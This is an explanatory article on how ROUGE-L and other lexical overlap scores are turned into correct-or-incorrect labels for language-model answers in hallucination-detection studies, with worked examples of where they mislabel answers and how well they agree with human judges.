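# Lexical overlap metrics as truth labels for free-form model answers

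## How does a similarity score become a correct or incorrect label?

Lexical overlap metrics compare two texts by counting the words or word sequences they share. The best known are BLEU, developed for machine translation in 2002, and ROUGE, developed for automatic summarisation in 2004. Researchers who study hallucination, in which a language model gives fluent but false answers, have since used these metrics to decide which of a model's answers are correct.

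Researchers need correct or incorrect labels to test detectors, which score how likely each answer is to be wrong without seeing the right answer. A test needs many labelled answers, and reading thousands by hand is slow, so many researchers automate the work with a label rule, which is a similarity score plus a threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, that the choice of labelling method strongly affects the conclusions drawn from an experiment, especially when models answer in free-form text.

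### From question to label

The procedure runs as follows, here with an invented question.

1. A dataset supplies a question and a reference answer, the stored answer against which the researcher will compare the model's. Reference answers are often one to three words long. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley".
2. The model answers in its own words: "The author of Frankenstein is Mary Shelley".
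3. A formula turns the two texts into a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1.
4. The researcher compares the score with a fixed threshold. An answer above the threshold counts as correct, and any other answer counts as incorrect.
5. The detector, which never sees the reference answer, gives the same generated answer its own score.
6. After some thousands of questions, the researcher measures how well the detector's scores separate the "incorrect" answers from the "correct" ones.

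*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used this procedure in a form that later papers still follow. Its largest model, the 30-billion-parameter OPT, answered about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3. By that rule, the model got 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions right. Both percentages depend on the label rule, even before any detector is applied. Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering partly because ground truth is easier to establish there, without paying for human evaluation, than in a task like summarisation.

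### ROUGE-L by hand

Lin, in *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the software package, defined ROUGE-L through the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts. This is the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference X of m words and an answer Y of n words, the score has two ingredients and a formula that combines them:

- recall: R = LCS(X, Y) / m
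- precision: P = LCS(X, Y) / n
- combined score: F = (1 + β²) · R · P / (R + β² · P)

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer that matches the reference. β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 the two count equally, and the formula becomes the F1 score, 2RP / (R + P), which simplifies to 2 · LCS / (m + n).

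In the *Frankenstein* example, the reference has two words and the answer has seven. Their longest common subsequence is "Mary Shelley", which is two words long. Recall is therefore 2/2 = 1, precision is 2/7 ≈ 0.29, and F1 is 4/9 ≈ 0.44. The answer is labeled correct with a threshold of 0.3, but a threshold of 0.5 wrongly labels it incorrect.

The label rule can just as easily mark an incorrect answer correct (a wrongly passed answer). If the model had replied "Percy Shelley", naming the author's husband, its answer would share one word with the two-word reference. Recall, precision and F1 would all be 0.5, above the 0.3 threshold.

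The score also depends on β. In the Document Understanding Conference, the large summarisation contest for which Lin developed the package, β was so large that only recall counted. The seven-word *Frankenstein* answer scores a perfect 1 on recall alone. Researchers who test detectors have mostly used the F1 version, in which every extra word lowers the score. When a dataset lists several acceptable answers, researchers usually score the model's answer against each one and keep the highest result, as Lin did with multiple reference summaries.

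Several other scores can replace ROUGE-L in a label rule. BLEU measures the share of the answer's word sequences, typically one to four words long, that also occur in the reference, and penalises answers that are too short. Token F1 combines precision and recall as above but counts shared words in any order, so it is never lower than ROUGE-L's F1. For example, "police killed the gunman" and "the gunman police killed", a pair from Lin's paper, contain the same four words, so their token F1 is 1, but their ROUGE-L is only 0.5. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually after the researcher has removed capitals, punctuation and articles. BLEURT and BERTScore use trained models to measure similarity instead of counting words.

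### What BLEU and ROUGE were for

Both metrics were meant to compare whole systems with little human labour. Lin wanted an alternative to manual evaluation, which even in a simple form would have taken more than 3,000 hours at the scale of the contest. To check whether ROUGE could stand in for that work, Lin computed each summarisation system's average ROUGE score and average human score, then measured the correlation between the two across systems. On the 2002 contest's single-document summaries of about 100 words, ROUGE-L reached a correlation of 0.99, with each system's average taken over 295 summaries.

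This is good evidence about averages but rather weak evidence about any one summary. A formula can be too harsh on one text and too generous on the next, and averaging over 295 texts cancels much of this error. Averaging over fewer texts may help less. In Lin's tests on 100-word summaries of several documents, where judges had scored roughly 30 to 60 summaries per system, ROUGE-L's correlation with the judges' scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.62 when it used a single reference summary. Lin says the small samples may be one reason, but condensing several documents is also a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

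In that check, human judges estimated how much of a human-written summary's content also appeared in the system's summary. Their scores did not measure truth either, because a system summary could cover most of that content and still contain a false statement.

A label rule applies the same formula to a single answer, so scoring errors no longer average out, and a correct answer that scores too low is labeled incorrect. The reference is also shorter, something like a name or a date instead of a summary of ten to a few hundred words. With a one-word reference, an answer of n distinct words can only get a ROUGE-L F1 of 0 or 2/(n + 1), so little of the original graded scale remains.

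Labeling answers also requires a threshold, which the original design did not need. Lin compared two candidates with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. This ranking is sensible because the sentence with the right meaning scores higher, and Lin presents it as a sign that ROUGE-L can work on single sentences. With a threshold of 0.3, however, both candidates are labeled correct, even though the second reverses who killed whom.

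### AUROC: scoring the detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen incorrect answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Suppose a detector scores three incorrect answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two correct answers at 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of an incorrect and a correct answer, the incorrect answer scores higher in all but one (0.3 and 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so they need not be probabilities, and nobody has to choose a cut-off for the detector.

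That last property is useful for free-form text. Kuhn and colleagues preferred AUROC to measures of whether stated probabilities are accurate, because a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, not to meanings. The probability of a meaning would be the sum of the probabilities of every possible phrasing, which is infeasible to compute.

However, AUROC needs a yes-or-no label for every answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, stress that AUROC is defined using true correctness, while the labels come from a rule that only approximates it. Researchers therefore report an estimate of the detector's AUROC. In the example above, if the rule mislabels the correct answer that scored 0.5 as incorrect, only the answer at 0.2 is still labeled correct. Every answer labeled incorrect then scores higher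 than 0.2, so the estimate rises from 0.83 to 1, although the detector has not changed.

### Cohen's kappa: scoring the labels

To judge the label rule itself, researchers compare its labels with those of human readers. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when most answers are correct, because a rule that marks everything correct will then agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance. Take 100 invented answers:

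| | People say correct | People say incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rule says correct | 65 | 5 |
| Rule says incorrect | 15 | 15 |

The rule and the people agree on 65 + 15 = 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. The rule marks 70% of the answers correct and the people mark 80% correct. If the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62 of the answers. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

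κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

A rule that marked all 100 answers correct would also agree with the people 80% of the time. Its expected agreement by chance would also be 80%, so its kappa would be 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

### The detectors and the datasets

The same few detectors appear often in this literature. Some use the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. Others use hidden states, the vectors of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

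- Perplexity is high when the model gave the tokens of its own answer low probability on average.
- Negative sequence probability multiplies the token probabilities together instead of averaging them, and flips the sign so that unlikely answers score high.
- Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the probability spreads over the groups.
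- EigenScore also samples several answers, but measures how widely their hidden states scatter, using the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of a matrix built from them.
- Effective rank estimates how many independent directions such a collection of hidden states occupies.
- A trained probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict correctness from hidden states.
- Answer length is simply the number of tokens or characters in the answer, which Santilli and colleagues include as a baseline.

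Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy and illustrate it with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the ordinary entropy over these three answers is 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives that meaning a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

Trained probes depend on labels at two stages, because the researcher trains the probe on one part of the labelled answers and tests it on another. If the same rule labels both parts, a probe can learn to predict the rule's mistakes and score higher on the test as a result.

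The datasets differ mainly in what the model gets to read and in how long the reference answers are.

| Dataset | Questions | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia, usually with no supporting text | A word or a very short phrase |
| NQ-Open | Real queries to Google's search engine, with no supporting text | A short phrase |
| SQuAD | Questions about a Wikipedia passage; version 2 adds some that have no answer | Words taken from the passage |
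| CoQA | A series of connected questions about a passage | Some short, some longer |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception | Mostly full sentences, with lists of true and false answers |

### Current practice

Much recent work now takes its main labels from an LLM judge instead of a similarity score. The judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct, usually with the reference answer in view. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-32B, prompted to mark an answer correct if it contains the important information from at least one accepted answer and contradicts none of them. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same judge. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that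 runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses GPT-4o-mini.

Researchers who use a judge still have to make some labelling choices, such as how to treat a model that declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues count such answers as hallucinations, whereas Li and colleagues drop them from the evaluation.

This newer work still uses similarity scores as a robustness check. Both Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues repeat part of their experiments with labels from ROUGE at a threshold of 0.3, from BLEURT, and from a second LLM judge, and both conclude that their methods hold up. Zhang and colleagues' results support that conclusion for the ranking of methods. Across the three alternative labellings and two datasets, their method beat both rivals in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by less than half a percentage point. The AUROC was much less stable.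 On TruthfulQA, with the same detector and answering model, it was 80.89% under the main judge's labels and 94.17% under ROUGE labels. A reader who compares AUROC figures across papers without checking how the answers were labelled could easily mistake a gap of that size for better detection.

Older published results still rest on overlap labels. Santilli and colleagues list six papers from 2023 to 2025 that used ROUGE to decide correctness, including the papers that introduced semantic entropy and EigenScore. The original AUROC figures for semantic entropy, 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, are based on labeling an answer correct when its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy still did well under other rules, but the alternatives they name, exact match and ROUGE-1 (which counts single shared words), also measure overlap.

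## Which answers do overlap scores mislabel, and why?

An overlap score depends only on which words two texts share and how long the texts are. A label rule that uses one can therefore wrongly fail a correct answer that has extra words or different words from the reference answer, and wrongly pass an incorrect answer that happens to repeat the reference's words. The examples below give ROUGE-L F1 scores, matching words exactly except for capitals and punctuation.

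### Extra words

Suppose an answer of L words contains the whole of an r-word reference answer. The longest common subsequence is then r words long, and the score is

F1 = 2r / (L + r)

No answer of L words can score higher than this against an r-word reference, so the formula is also a ceiling. To score above a threshold t, an answer must have fewer than r(2/t − 1) words. At the two most common thresholds, this gives the following limits:

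| Words in the reference answer | Longest answer that can score above 0.3 | Longest answer that can score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 words | 2 words |
| 2 | 11 words | 5 words |
| 3 | 16 words | 8 words |
| 5 | 28 words | 14 words |
| 10 | 56 words | 29 words |

The limits are tightest for one-word references. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reply has 12 words, so it scores 2/13, or about 0.15, and fails at either threshold. The paper reports that this is ROUGE's most common type of error.

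An answer can fail this way without adding any information. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's answer to the question of which city the River Yarra flows through. The reference is "Melbourne". The model named the city in a nine-word sentence, then added ten words saying that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The full answer scores 0.10. Without the addition, "The River Yarra flows through the city of Melbourne" still scores only 0.20, because only one of its nine words is in the reference. Two of the others name the river in the question, and the remaining six are the ordinary wording of a full sentence.

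Answers of this length are typical of chat models. Valjakka and colleagues took 138 answers that two annotators had both accepted and used a language model to delete everything except the core answer, which reduced the median length from 51 words to 12. Against a one-word reference, even a 12-word core answer scores about 0.15.

Asking for brevity only partly helps. Janiak and colleagues told their models to answer "as briefly as possible", but the models often failed to do so. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which usually takes more than five words.

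Santilli and colleagues attribute the problem to a change in the systems being evaluated. Researchers first applied these scores to systems trained on a dataset's own answers, so the outputs were already short like the references. A general-purpose model has not been trained this way. Putting a few example answers in the prompt brings its style closer to the references, but Santilli and colleagues note that this only partly solves the problem.

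Longer references raise the limit but don't remove it. A 100-word answer can score above 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words. This fits Janiak and colleagues' observation that Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

### Different words for the same answer

Lowering the threshold keeps some long correct answers from being marked wrong, but it can't help an answer that shares no word with the reference, because that answer scores 0. In one of Janiak and colleagues' examples, the question asks for an element that a topographic map shows. The reference is "relief" and the model answers "elevation", which is reasonable but scores 0.

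Formatting can also give a correct answer a low score. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that "100GB" scores 0 against "100gigabytes", because each counts as a single word. With a space before the unit, "100 GB" would share one of its two words with "100 gigabytes" and score 0.5, the same as the wrong answer "200 gigabytes". In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 37.5% of the correct answers had a ROUGE-L score below 0.2, and they used GPT-4o-mini as a judge instead.

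Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, catalogued such mismatches in more detail. They collected 493 answers that human annotators had accepted but exact match had rejected, and sorted them by the reason for the mismatch. ROUGE-L is more lenient than exact match, so it rescues some of their examples but not others:

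| Reason for the mismatch | Pair of equivalent answers | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "a virtual reality simulator" / "a virtual reality world" | 0.75 |
| Added or missing word | "citizens" / "ordinary citizens" | 0.67 |
| Two forms of a name | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" / "B. R. Ambedkar" | 0.33 |
| Answer inside a sentence | "1995" / "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" | 0.22 |
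| Date given less precisely | "1524" / "the 16th century" | 0 |
| More elaborate wording | "Typically, no" / "not required in all jurisdictions" | 0 |

Only the top two pairs pass at both thresholds. The two forms of Ambedkar's name pass at 0.3 and fail at 0.5, and the remaining pairs fail at both. The virtual reality pair scores high because the texts share three words, which doesn't establish that they mean the same thing. "A virtual reality headset" would also score 0.75, although a headset is a different thing.

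Punctuation causes smaller versions of the same problem. Kamalloo and colleagues list "s-block" and "s block" as a mismatch. Software that deletes the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which shares no word with "s block". Replacing the hyphen with a space makes the two identical.

### Correct answers missing from the reference list

Some correct answers are not rewordings of the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues cite the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", for which the dataset's reference answer is "Peking". A model that answers "Jicheng", a much older name for the city, is correct but scores 0. Recognising this requires knowledge of Beijing's history, which comparing the two words doesn't provide.

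One remedy is to add more reference answers. Kamalloo and colleagues had two annotators judge answers from 12 systems to 301 questions. The annotators had a search engine to help and were not told which answers came from the dataset. Kamalloo and colleagues then added every accepted answer to the references. This corrects the labels for answers that have already been judged, but a new model may give a correct answer that is not on the list.

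For some questions, a complete list of correct answers may not exist. The two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list, or had an answer that changes with time, such as the latest series of a television show. When a new series comes out, the fixed reference answer becomes wrong, and the label rule then marks up-to-date answers as incorrect.

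### Wrong answers that share words with the reference

A false answer can pass because it shares enough words with the reference. In Janiak and colleagues' data, a model was asked how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* has. It answered "23 episodes", and the reference is "24 episodes". Each text has two words and they share one, so the score is 0.5.

This answer passes a threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, its label depends on whether a score of exactly 0.5 passes. According to Valjakka and colleagues, the paper that introduced EigenScore required more than 0.5, while Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, in a 2024 paper on detecting false answers from hidden states, required at least 0.5. Only the second rule would mislabel this wrong answer as correct. Scores exactly equal to the threshold are common with very short texts.

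Longer references can raise the scores of wrong answers. If the dataset stored "Season 14 of Grey's Anatomy has 24 episodes" and the model gave the same sentence with 23 instead of 24, the two texts would share seven of eight words and score about 0.88.

Overlap scores also mislabel answers that differ by a negation, since one small word can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving the rest intact. One TruthfulQA question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and one reference answer is "Yes, you can teach an old dog new tricks". The invented answer "No, you cannot teach an old dog new tricks" shares seven of its nine words with that reference and scores 0.78. Valjakka and colleagues print a real model answer of about 70 words, which says that an old dog can learn new tricks and adds advice on training. The annotators accepted it, but its best score against the two references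 shown in the paper is about 0.19. Any threshold between these two scores passes the false answer and fails the true one.

### Recall and lists of guesses

Santilli and colleagues also tested a label rule that uses ROUGE-L recall instead of F1. Recall does not depend on the length of the answer, so extra words cannot lower the score. The *Pride and Prejudice* sentence contains its whole reference, "1813", so its recall is 1.

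Their rule set the recall threshold at 1, so an answer must contain every word of the reference in the right order. This corrects the length error and correctly rejects "23 episodes", whose recall is 0.5. Synonyms still fail, as do answers that leave out any part of the reference. "Citizens" fails against the reference "ordinary citizens", for example, although "ordinary citizens" passes against the reference "citizens".

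Recall does not penalize wrong words. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model can therefore score well by giving several wrong answers alongside the correct one. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference is "Canberra". The answers "Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Perth or Brisbane" and "not Canberra" both get a recall of 1.

F1 gives some protection against lists, because each additional guess lengthens the answer and lowers its score. The list of five cities scores 0.29, just below the 0.3 threshold. But a shorter hedge passes. "Sydney or Canberra" scores 0.5, the same as "Canberra, of course", and "Not Canberra" scores 0.67, higher than both. The penalty depends on the number of extra words, not on whether they withdraw the answer, add a rival to it or only add emphasis.

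Switching from F1 to recall therefore replaces one set of errors with another. The switch is worthwhile when models write full sentences that each give one answer. It becomes risky when the answers are hedged, or when someone trains or selects models to score well on recall.

### Refusals

Models sometimes decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't have enough information to answer this question". Such a reply rarely shares a word with a short factual reference, so it scores at or near 0 and is labeled incorrect. Hallucination benchmarks usually count incorrect answers as hallucinations, so an admission of ignorance gets the same label as an invented fact.

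Overlap scores can label an expression of uncertainty as correct when the reference is also in the first person. TruthfulQA asks whether "you" only own a gun for self-defence, and one reference is "I do not own a gun". The reply "I am not sure" shares "I" and "not" with that reference and scores 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 labels it correct.

Researchers who use human or LLM judges can separate refusals from false answers, but they disagree about how to treat refusals. Janiak and colleagues had their LLM judge label each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", then counted refusals as hallucinations. Li and colleagues drop refusals. Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators to label "I am not sure" as not a hallucination, because it asserts nothing false.

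The choice can change the results considerably. In one of Janiak and colleagues' experiments, the model Llama saw five example answers before each of 3,610 NQ-Open questions. It refused 692 of them, and the judge marked 29.2% of all its answers correct. From these figures, the share of hallucinated answers is:

- about 71% if refusals count as hallucinations,
- about 64% if the researcher drops them,
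- about 52% if they count as answers without a hallucination.

The number of refusals also varies greatly with the prompt and the dataset. Without the five examples in the prompt, the same model refused only 139 of the NQ-Open questions. Mistral, also without examples, refused 2 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions, so the choice of how to treat refusals hardly matters there.

Counting refusals as incorrect is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often a model gives a useful answer. It is harder to defend when testing hallucination detectors, because a detector then gets credit for flagging replies in which the model openly declines to answer. Overlap scores do not distinguish refusals from other answers labeled incorrect, so a researcher who wants to treat refusals separately has to identify them another way.

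### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

Many of these errors involve the question of what "correct" should mean when an answer contains more than the reference. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish reference faithfulness, which requires the reference to support everything in the answer, from factual correctness, which requires only that nothing in the answer is false or contradicts the reference.

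Their formal definitions treat an answer *a* as a set of claims and the dataset's reference answers as a set *R*. They write R ⊨ c if the references give sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c if the references contradict it. R ⊭ c means that the references do not support c, which is weaker than contradiction: the reference "Paris" neither supports nor contradicts a claim about the year in which the city was founded. A label of 1 means that the answer contains a hallucination:

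- reference faithfulness: y_faith(a, R) = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim c for which R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise
- factual correctness: y_fact(a, R) = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or which is verifiable and not true, and 0 otherwise

A claim is "verifiable" if it states something specific, such as a date, name or number, and "true" if the annotators judged it correct. They checked claims against the reference first, then against outside sources such as Wikipedia if the reference did not settle the matter.

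Valjakka and colleagues compare the criteria on four kinds of answer. The table shows the results for the question "What is the capital of France?", with the reference "Paris", and adds the overlap score. The last three answers are their examples.

| Kind of answer | Example | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | "Paris" | No hallucination | No hallucination | 1 |
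| Correct answer with a false detail | "Paris, founded in 1887" | Hallucination | Hallucination | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer | "Lyon" | Hallucination | Hallucination | 0 |
| Correct answer with a true detail | "Paris, the capital of France" | Hallucination | No hallucination | 0.33 |

The criteria give different labels only when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks. The extra words in the example mostly repeat the question, so the remark that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria is a clearer case. Chat models add such details very often, so the criteria disagree on many ordinary answers.

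Factual correctness can be a stricter criterion than lexical overlap because it applies to the whole answer. "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the founding date is false, even though the model named the right city.

Which criterion is right depends on the task. When a model summarises a document or answers from retrieved passages, users often want it to stay within the source, so an unsupported addition is a fault even if it is true. A trivia dataset is different because its one-word reference doesn't include everything a good answer may contain.

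### Why similarity to a short reference cannot measure factual correctness

In the table above, the answer with the false detail scores higher than the answer with the true one only because it is one word shorter. No threshold labels both answers correctly. Both pass at 0.3, both fail at 0.5, and only the answer with the false detail passes at a threshold between 0.33 and 0.40.

Some true and false answers get the same score under any formula that combines overlap and length. For example, "Paris, birthplace of Voltaire" is true, while "Paris, birthplace of Napoleon" is false because Napoleon was born in Corsica, a fact that appears in neither the answer nor the reference. Both answers have four words and share exactly one with the reference. Any score that depends only on the shared words and the lengths of the answer and the reference is therefore the same for both, and a label rule based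 on that score must give them the same label.

Overlap scores also fail to distinguish a contradiction from a missing answer. "Lyon" and "I am not sure" both score 0, although only "Lyon" contradicts the reference. Factual correctness depends on this distinction because only the contradiction is a hallucination.

Valjakka and colleagues classify label rules of this kind as versions of reference faithfulness, because they check an answer only against the reference. That describes the evidence the rules use better than what they measure. A strict test of faithfulness would accept the nine-word sentence about the River Yarra, which makes no claim beyond the reference and the question, and it would reject "23 episodes". ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 also penalises additions, but it counts words rather than claims, so it rejects the Yarra sentence and accepts "23 episodes".

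Human labels also depend on the criterion annotators use. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference, to accept extra detail that did not contradict it, and not to use their own knowledge. Those annotators would accept "Paris, founded in 1887" when the reference is "Paris", because the reference does not contradict the date. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators would look up the date and reject the answer.

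## How closely do overlap labels agree with human judges?

Researchers measure how often a label rule is right by having people judge a sample of the same answers and comparing the two sets of labels. Six groups did this between 2023 and 2026, and their results ranged from 96% agreement to little better than chance. Answer length accounts for much of that range, because overlap labels agree well with people on answers of a few words but poorly on full sentences. The groups also sampled answers differently and gave their annotators different instructions.

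### The check behind the 0.3 threshold

Kuhn and colleagues knew that automatic scores for free-form text often match human evaluation poorly, so they checked their own rule, which labels an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3. They judged 200 of OPT's answers from each of their two datasets by hand, with the reference answer in view. The rule matched the human judgment on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers, with a sampling uncertainty of roughly three percentage points for TriviaQA and four for CoQA.

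The 96% agreement on TriviaQA is stronger evidence for the rule than the 89% agreement on CoQA. The rule marked about 82% of CoQA answers correct. If human judges marked a similar share correct, then marking every answer correct would already match their judgments about 82% of the time, and 89% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. The rule marked only about half of TriviaQA answers correct, so on the same assumption, 96% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9.

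### Lexical matching and the accuracy of whole systems

Two other studies from 2023 examined whether lexical matching correctly measures a question-answering system's overall accuracy. Neither tested ROUGE-L with a threshold, but both show how word matching performs on longer answers.

Kamalloo and colleagues asked their annotators whether each answer was true, not whether it matched a reference. Two of the researchers served as the annotators, and a third person settled the 202 answers on which they disagreed. Their agreement before that was 0.73 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that allows more than two annotators. Human judgment raised the accuracy of the 12 systems by an average of 24 percentage points over exact match. The gain was far from even, as four of the systems show:

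| System | Exact match | Average token F1 | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 62.6% | 73.1% |

Across 12 systems, the rank correlation with human judgment (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1. Exact match ranked EMDR², which searches Wikipedia and returns short answers, first. It ranked InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered from memory, eleventh when prompted with examples, but human judges ranked that version first.

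The study used only 301 questions, so InstructGPT's 2.7-point lead over EMDR² amounts to about eight answers, too few to settle which system was best. The gain of almost 59 points for InstructGPT without examples is too large to be explained by the small sample.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used a much larger sample. They labelled five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA, and released the labels as the EVOUNA dataset. They judged answers against the reference even when it contained a factual error. They also removed questions whose answers change over time and questions with badly faulty references. That probably helps explain why their annotators agreed so well. On samples of 500 answers per system from each dataset, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for Natural Questions and 0.97 to 1.00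 for TriviaQA.

Their lexical rule required DPR + FiD, a search-based system trained to give short answers, to match a reference answer exactly. The four language models only had to include a reference answer somewhere in their response.

| System | Natural Questions: lexical rule | Natural Questions: people | TriviaQA: lexical rule | TriviaQA: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 59.2% | 68.9% | 73.5% | 81.5% |
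| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 89.6% |

The rule, which looks for the reference anywhere in the answer, understated every system's accuracy, by 10 to 17 points on Natural Questions and by about 8 on TriviaQA. It swapped ChatGPT-3.5 and DPR + FiD in the Natural Questions ranking and left the TriviaQA ranking unchanged, a smaller effect than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write that the rankings diverge significantly. Kamalloo and colleagues found much larger changes in ranking, probably mostly because they used exact match, which rejects many long answers that this rule accepts.

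Nearly all the rule's mistakes on individual answers were correct answers that it marked wrong. For ChatGPT-4 on Natural Questions, the published percentages imply that the rule wrongly failed about 17% of all answers and wrongly passed fewer than 1%. The rule ignores length, so extra words cannot cause these failures, which must come from different wording or from correct answers missing from the reference list.

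BERTScore did worse. Wang and colleagues placed the question before both the reference and the answer, and accepted any answer that scored at least 0.5. On Natural Questions, the resulting labels matched the human ones for 68% to 76% of answers, depending on the system. For Bing Chat, they matched for 67.5% of answers, while a rule that accepted every answer would have matched for 79.9%. BERTScore did worse than that rule for three of the five systems on Natural Questions and four of the five on TriviaQA. The researchers chose 0.5 as the most natural threshold and did not fit it to the data, so a different threshold might have worked better.

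### A sample chosen for conflicts

The most quoted figures against ROUGE come from *The Illusion of Progress*. Three annotators labelled 200 answers that the chat model Mistral had given to NQ-Open questions as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers then counted refusals as incorrect. The annotators were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and their kappa was 0.799. The researchers compared the annotators' consensus with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge:

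| Label source | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Precision and recall here describe the labels, not the word counts inside the ROUGE formula. Precision is the share of answers marked incorrect that people also found incorrect. Recall is the share of the answers people found incorrect that the label source also marked incorrect. The figures fit a sample of 70 incorrect and 130 correct answers, divided as follows:

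| | People say correct | People say incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L says correct | 30 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L says incorrect | 100 | 67 |

ROUGE-L rejected 167 of the 200 answers, including 67 of the 70 wrong ones and 100 of the 130 correct ones. Its precision in detecting wrong answers is therefore 67/167, and its recall is 67/70. Cohen's kappa for these counts is 0.142, which is evidently what the "agreement" column reports. ROUGE-L caught almost every wrong answer only because it rejected most answers. The LLM judge caught just as many wrong answers but rejected only about 24 correct ones.

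The table and abstract in both versions of *The Illusion of Progress* show that ROUGE has low precision and high recall. However, a sentence in the preprint describes the reverse, that ROUGE has "high precision" but misses many hallucinations. The version published at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, corrects that sentence but keeps another that credits ROUGE with "high precision".

A more serious limit is that Janiak and colleagues chose many answers on which ROUGE and the LLM judge gave conflicting labels, because they wanted to study how ROUGE fails. The counts imply that between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers were conflicts, although the appendix incorrectly describes all of them that way. If ROUGE and the judge had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have labeled each incorrect answer as incorrect, and their recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.91.

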